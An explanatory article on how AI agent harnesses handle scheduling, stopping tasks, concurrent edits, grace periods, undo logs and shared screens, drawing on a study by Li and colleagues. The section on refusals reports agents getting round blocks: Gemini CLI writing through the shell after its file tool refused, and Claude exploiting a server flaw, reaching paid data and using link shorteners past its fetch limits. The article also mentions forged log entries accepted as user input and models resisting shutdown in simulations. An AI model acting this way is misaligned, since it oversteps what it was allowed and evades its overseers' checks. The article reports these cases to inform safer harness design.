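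Li and colleagues separated the first two verdicts with a test that James Anderson proposed in 1972 for any mechanism that controls access. Programs must be unable to bypass or tamper with the mechanism, and it must be simple enough to verify. A rule in a prompt fails all three requirements because the model may not follow it, text from a web page may contradict it, and nobody can check in advance what the model will do.

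Scheduling is where an AI agent differs most from an operating system. The kernel chooses the next program by a fixed policy, but a model chooses its next action based on everything in its prompt, including web pages and files it has read. A stranger's web page can therefore add work to the agent's queue. The study lists preemption and time slices as missing from agents. Priority exists only as emphasis in the prompt, so a safety check can wait behind a long task without anyone noticing.

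Li and colleagues also found no locks between parallel tool calls or agents, no deadlock detection, and no way to make several steps take effect together or not at all. All six mechanisms for limiting and accounting for resources were missing, including a token budget. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that agents need several quotas at once, covering tokens, tool calls, time and cost. For example, an agent that waits all night for a rented graphics card could stay within a token quota because it uses almost no tokens.

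These verdicts describe the products as shipped, and a scheduler such as AgentRM can add a time limit from outside. Most of the verdicts also rest on analysis alone. Li and colleagues tested 25 mechanisms experimentally and changed two verdicts from missing to degraded. They calculate that at least half of the 116 would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, but they didn't choose the 25 to be representative of the rest.

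### A stop command that missed its target

One of the experiments tested whether an agent can stop a task that it started in the background. The products were Claude Code, Codex CLI (the command-line version of Codex) and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Each ran in a fresh container, a closed-off environment, with no route to the internet. A script replaced the model and issued the product's own commands, so the results depend only on the harness. All five runs of each product gave the same result:

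| Product | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.289 | Reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running |
| Codex CLI | 0.160.0 | Stopped the process |
| Gemini CLI | 0.62.0 | Could list background processes but had no tool to stop them |

The failure arises because the name of a task can refer to the wrong process. Suppose an agent starts a test server:

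1. The harness starts a shell, a small program that runs commands, and lists it as task 7.
2. The shell starts the server as a separate process.
3. The agent asks the harness to stop task 7, and the harness ends the shell.
4. The server has lost its parent process. The operating system assigns it to *init*, the first process on the machine, and the server keeps running.
5. The harness deletes task 7, so nothing on its list refers to the server any more.

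The server still holds its memory and its network port. If the agent starts a replacement, it gets a "port in use" error, and its task list doesn't show why. If the process were a training job, other agents might wait for a graphics card that the harness lists as free.

Codex CLI avoids this by sending Ctrl-C to the command's terminal session. The terminal normally passes the signal to the shell and the program the shell is running. But a program can ignore Ctrl-C, so stopping it reliably also requires a way to end the process by force. Li and colleagues recommend that a task's name refer to the process and all its descendants, and that the harness check afterwards that none of them are still running.

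The experiment shows what happens when an agent stops its own background task, not when a person ends the agent. Ending the agent may cause a similar problem, because Claude Code and Gemini CLI also left background processes behind. Five runs are few, but a scripted test should give the same result each time, so the findings are more likely to change with the next version of each product than with more runs.

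### Two edits to one file

Suppose an agent reads a file with ten lines. While it works out a change to line 3, a colleague adds an eleventh line. The agent then writes back its ten-line version, which erases the colleague's line. A write tool can prevent this by rejecting the write if the file has changed since the agent read it.

In scripted tests, only Claude Code's own write tool made this check. The write tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the newer edit, and so did a shell command in all three products.

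Li and colleagues then let a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, run the agents. In 99 of 99 valid runs, it kept the other edit, either by reading the file again before writing or by adding its text at the end. They excluded another 12 runs because the write didn't complete.

This is good evidence that a capable model can share a file without a lock. Keeping the other edit also didn't interfere with the agent's own task, whereas in ClashBench an agent that left the other task alone could fail its own. But the result comes from one model, and by the study's statistical method, 99 successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 4%. At that rate, a team whose agents make 500 such edits a day could lose up to about 18 of them.

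Rereading also fails if the colleague saves the eleventh line after the agent rereads the file but before it writes, because the agent's write then erases the line. Checking for changes at the moment of writing prevents almost all of these losses, and a lock that everyone respects prevents all of them.

### Agents that work around a refusal

When a harness blocks an action, the agent keeps running and can try something else. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips approval prompts. In all five runs with the real model, the agent used the shell to write a file there, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. The check was outside the model but covered only the file tool. A restriction on the whole process would also cover the shell.

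Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour on real websites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. In another type of case, it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.

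Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. The report therefore shows that Claude sometimes treats a refusal as an obstacle, but not how often.

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and in July it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide. This was detected and reported only after two months, a delay the police called unacceptable, and by then stopping the agent would have achieved nothing.

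Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. This removes the whole resource instead of blocking one route to it, but evaluations that need the internet can't run in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more selective method. A classifier, which sorts actions into allowed and suspicious ones, checks for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The blocked action has no effects to undo, and the agent can't look for another route, but earlier steps of the same task may be left incomplete.

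Such a monitor can fail too, especially if it is a model. Li and colleagues gave the monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI five kinds of faulty reply, such as an empty one or none at all. In all ten combinations, the harness blocked the action, but only after one to three minutes of retries. With a working model as the monitor, Codex CLI approved all 30 harmless actions and Claude Code approved 14 of 15. The one mistaken refusal came with a message that the agent could try another tool. Both monitors also read text the agent has written, which might influence their decisions, but the study didn't test this.

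The Jerusalem Post reports that some models have also acted against a threatened shutdown in simulations. Research on safe interruptibility aims to train agents not to resist, and this may work, but a stop that depends on the agent's cooperation is least reliable in the cases where people most need it.

### Halfway through a three-step job

Suppose an agent handles a customer's order. It marks the order as paid in a file, charges the customer's card $80 and emails a receipt. What an operator has to do after ending the agent depends on the moment of the stop:

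| Moment of the stop | What remains | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | Nothing | Start the job later |
| During the edit | Possibly a damaged file | Restore the old copy |
| Between edit and charge | A "paid" order without a payment | Undo the edit or charge the card |
| After the agent requests the charge, before the reply | Either a charge or none | Ask the payment company |
| Between charge and email | A charge without a receipt | Send the email or refund the money |
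| After the email | A finished job | Nothing |

The fourth case is the worst. The harness adds a tool call's result to the agent's history only after the call finishes. If the operator ends the agent just before the result is added, the card may have been charged without the history showing it. An agent that resumes from this history may charge the card again, and the customer pays $160. Li and colleagues found no guarantee in the three products against repeating a step this way.

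It is fully safe to stop the agent only before the edit or after the email. Stopping it between the charge and the email is tolerable if someone is certain to finish the job. The order of the steps helps, because the easiest one to undo comes first. The harness can restore the file exactly. A refund returns the money, but both the charge and the refund appear on the customer's statement, and the email can't be taken back. The agent could also write "payment started" in the file first and change it to "paid" after the charge, so that the file is never wrong.

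**Grace periods.** The harness can ask the agent to stop, give it a limited time to reach a safe point and then end it by force, much as Linux asks a task to yield before interrupting it. Unix-like systems have one signal that a program can respond to by saving its work and another that it can't block. Li and colleagues found that in the three products, a person can kill an agent but can't send it an orderly request to stop. A person can type "please stop", but the response depends on the model. Li and colleagues recommend that the harness both deliver the request and enforce the deadline.

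In the example, the harness could block new charges once the grace period begins but let the agent finish a charge already in progress and send the receipt. The model and tool calls that Zhu and colleagues timed typically took seconds, so 30 seconds should normally be enough. A test suite that runs for ten minutes would exceed the deadline, but ending it by force usually does no harm because the agent can run it again.

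A grace period also gives a harmful agent more time to do damage. An agent that deletes one wrong file every 5 seconds would delete about six more during a 30-second grace period. In an emergency, the harness should immediately refuse all new tool calls and leave any unfinished work to a person.

The harness is better placed than the operating system to recognise safe points. The operating system can detect that a program has opened a network connection, but not that the connection carries a card payment. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore proposes a layer that interprets agents' actions and leaves final enforcement to the ordinary operating system beneath it. For this job, the harness would wait for the payment company's reply, and the operating system would end the process if the harness got stuck.

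**Records for undoing.** Li and colleagues call for a log that records each step before it runs, as databases do. For this order, the log might read:

```
1. About to change order 1042 from "unpaid" to "paid"
2. Change made
3. About to charge $80, reference 1042-A
```

If the log ends there, a charge may have gone through, so the harness can look up reference 1042-A with the payment company before it does anything else. If the company ignores a second charge with the same reference, the harness can also retry the charge. Line 1 contains the old value, which the harness needs to undo the edit.

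Existing products do part of this. Claude Code can return files and the conversation to an earlier checkpoint, but according to its documentation, this doesn't undo changes made through shell commands or most changes made by sub-agents.

The agent must also be unable to alter the log. An operating system keeps a paused program's registers where the program can't reach them. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session records when running without approval prompts. When the researchers added a forged entry in the right format, all three products tested accepted it as a message from the user when they resumed, in 24 of 24 runs. A false entry could make a harness that relied on such a record skip a charge or repeat one.

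### Taking over a shared screen

Li and colleagues leave out agents that control a desktop, but the problem of the two edits affects them too. Suppose an agent takes a screenshot, sees a "Save" button and spends 5 seconds deciding to click it. If the user closes that window in the meantime, and the window behind it has a "Delete" button in the same place, the agent clicks "Delete" instead.

A file tool can check whether a file has changed, but a screen changes all the time, even if only the clock in the corner does. The harness could instead take a second screenshot of the area around the button just before the click and cancel the click if that area has changed. This shortens the risky period from seconds to a fraction of a second.

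Interrupting an agent mid-action causes other problems. To drag a file into a folder, an agent presses the mouse button, moves the pointer and releases the button. If the user grabs the mouse halfway and the agent then releases the button, the file may land in the wrong folder. If the harness stops the agent instead, the button stays down and the user's next movement continues the drag. The harness therefore has to cancel the drag and release any keys the agent is holding before it hands control to the user.

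If the user clicks on a chat window while the agent is typing into a form, the rest of the agent's text goes into the chat. If the agent then presses Enter, the chat program may send the text, which nobody can undo.

When an agent controls a mouse and keyboard, a safe point is a moment when no button or key is down and no text is half typed. These moments come often, because most clicks and keystrokes take a fraction of a second. The grace period has to be short, since people expect the pointer to respond immediately. A harness can reasonably make an operator wait 10 seconds for a card payment to finish, but that is too long for a user to wait for the mouse.

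When the agent gets the screen back, it needs a new screenshot and a message that someone else has used the computer. The simulated drones received a similar signal that another controller had taken over.

Forcibly switching a screen between agents is harder than switching a processor between programs. The system would have to save the pointer's position, the active window, the contents of the clipboard and any half-completed form. Some state would still be lost, since an open menu usually closes when another window becomes active. Claude Code's screen lock and separate virtual displays both avoid this problem.

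The harness may still have to break a lock, for instance if the first agent has crashed or sits idle without releasing it. It then has to confirm that the first agent has stopped before giving the screen to the second. If it relies on a stop command that reports success while the process keeps running, both agents may move the same pointer.
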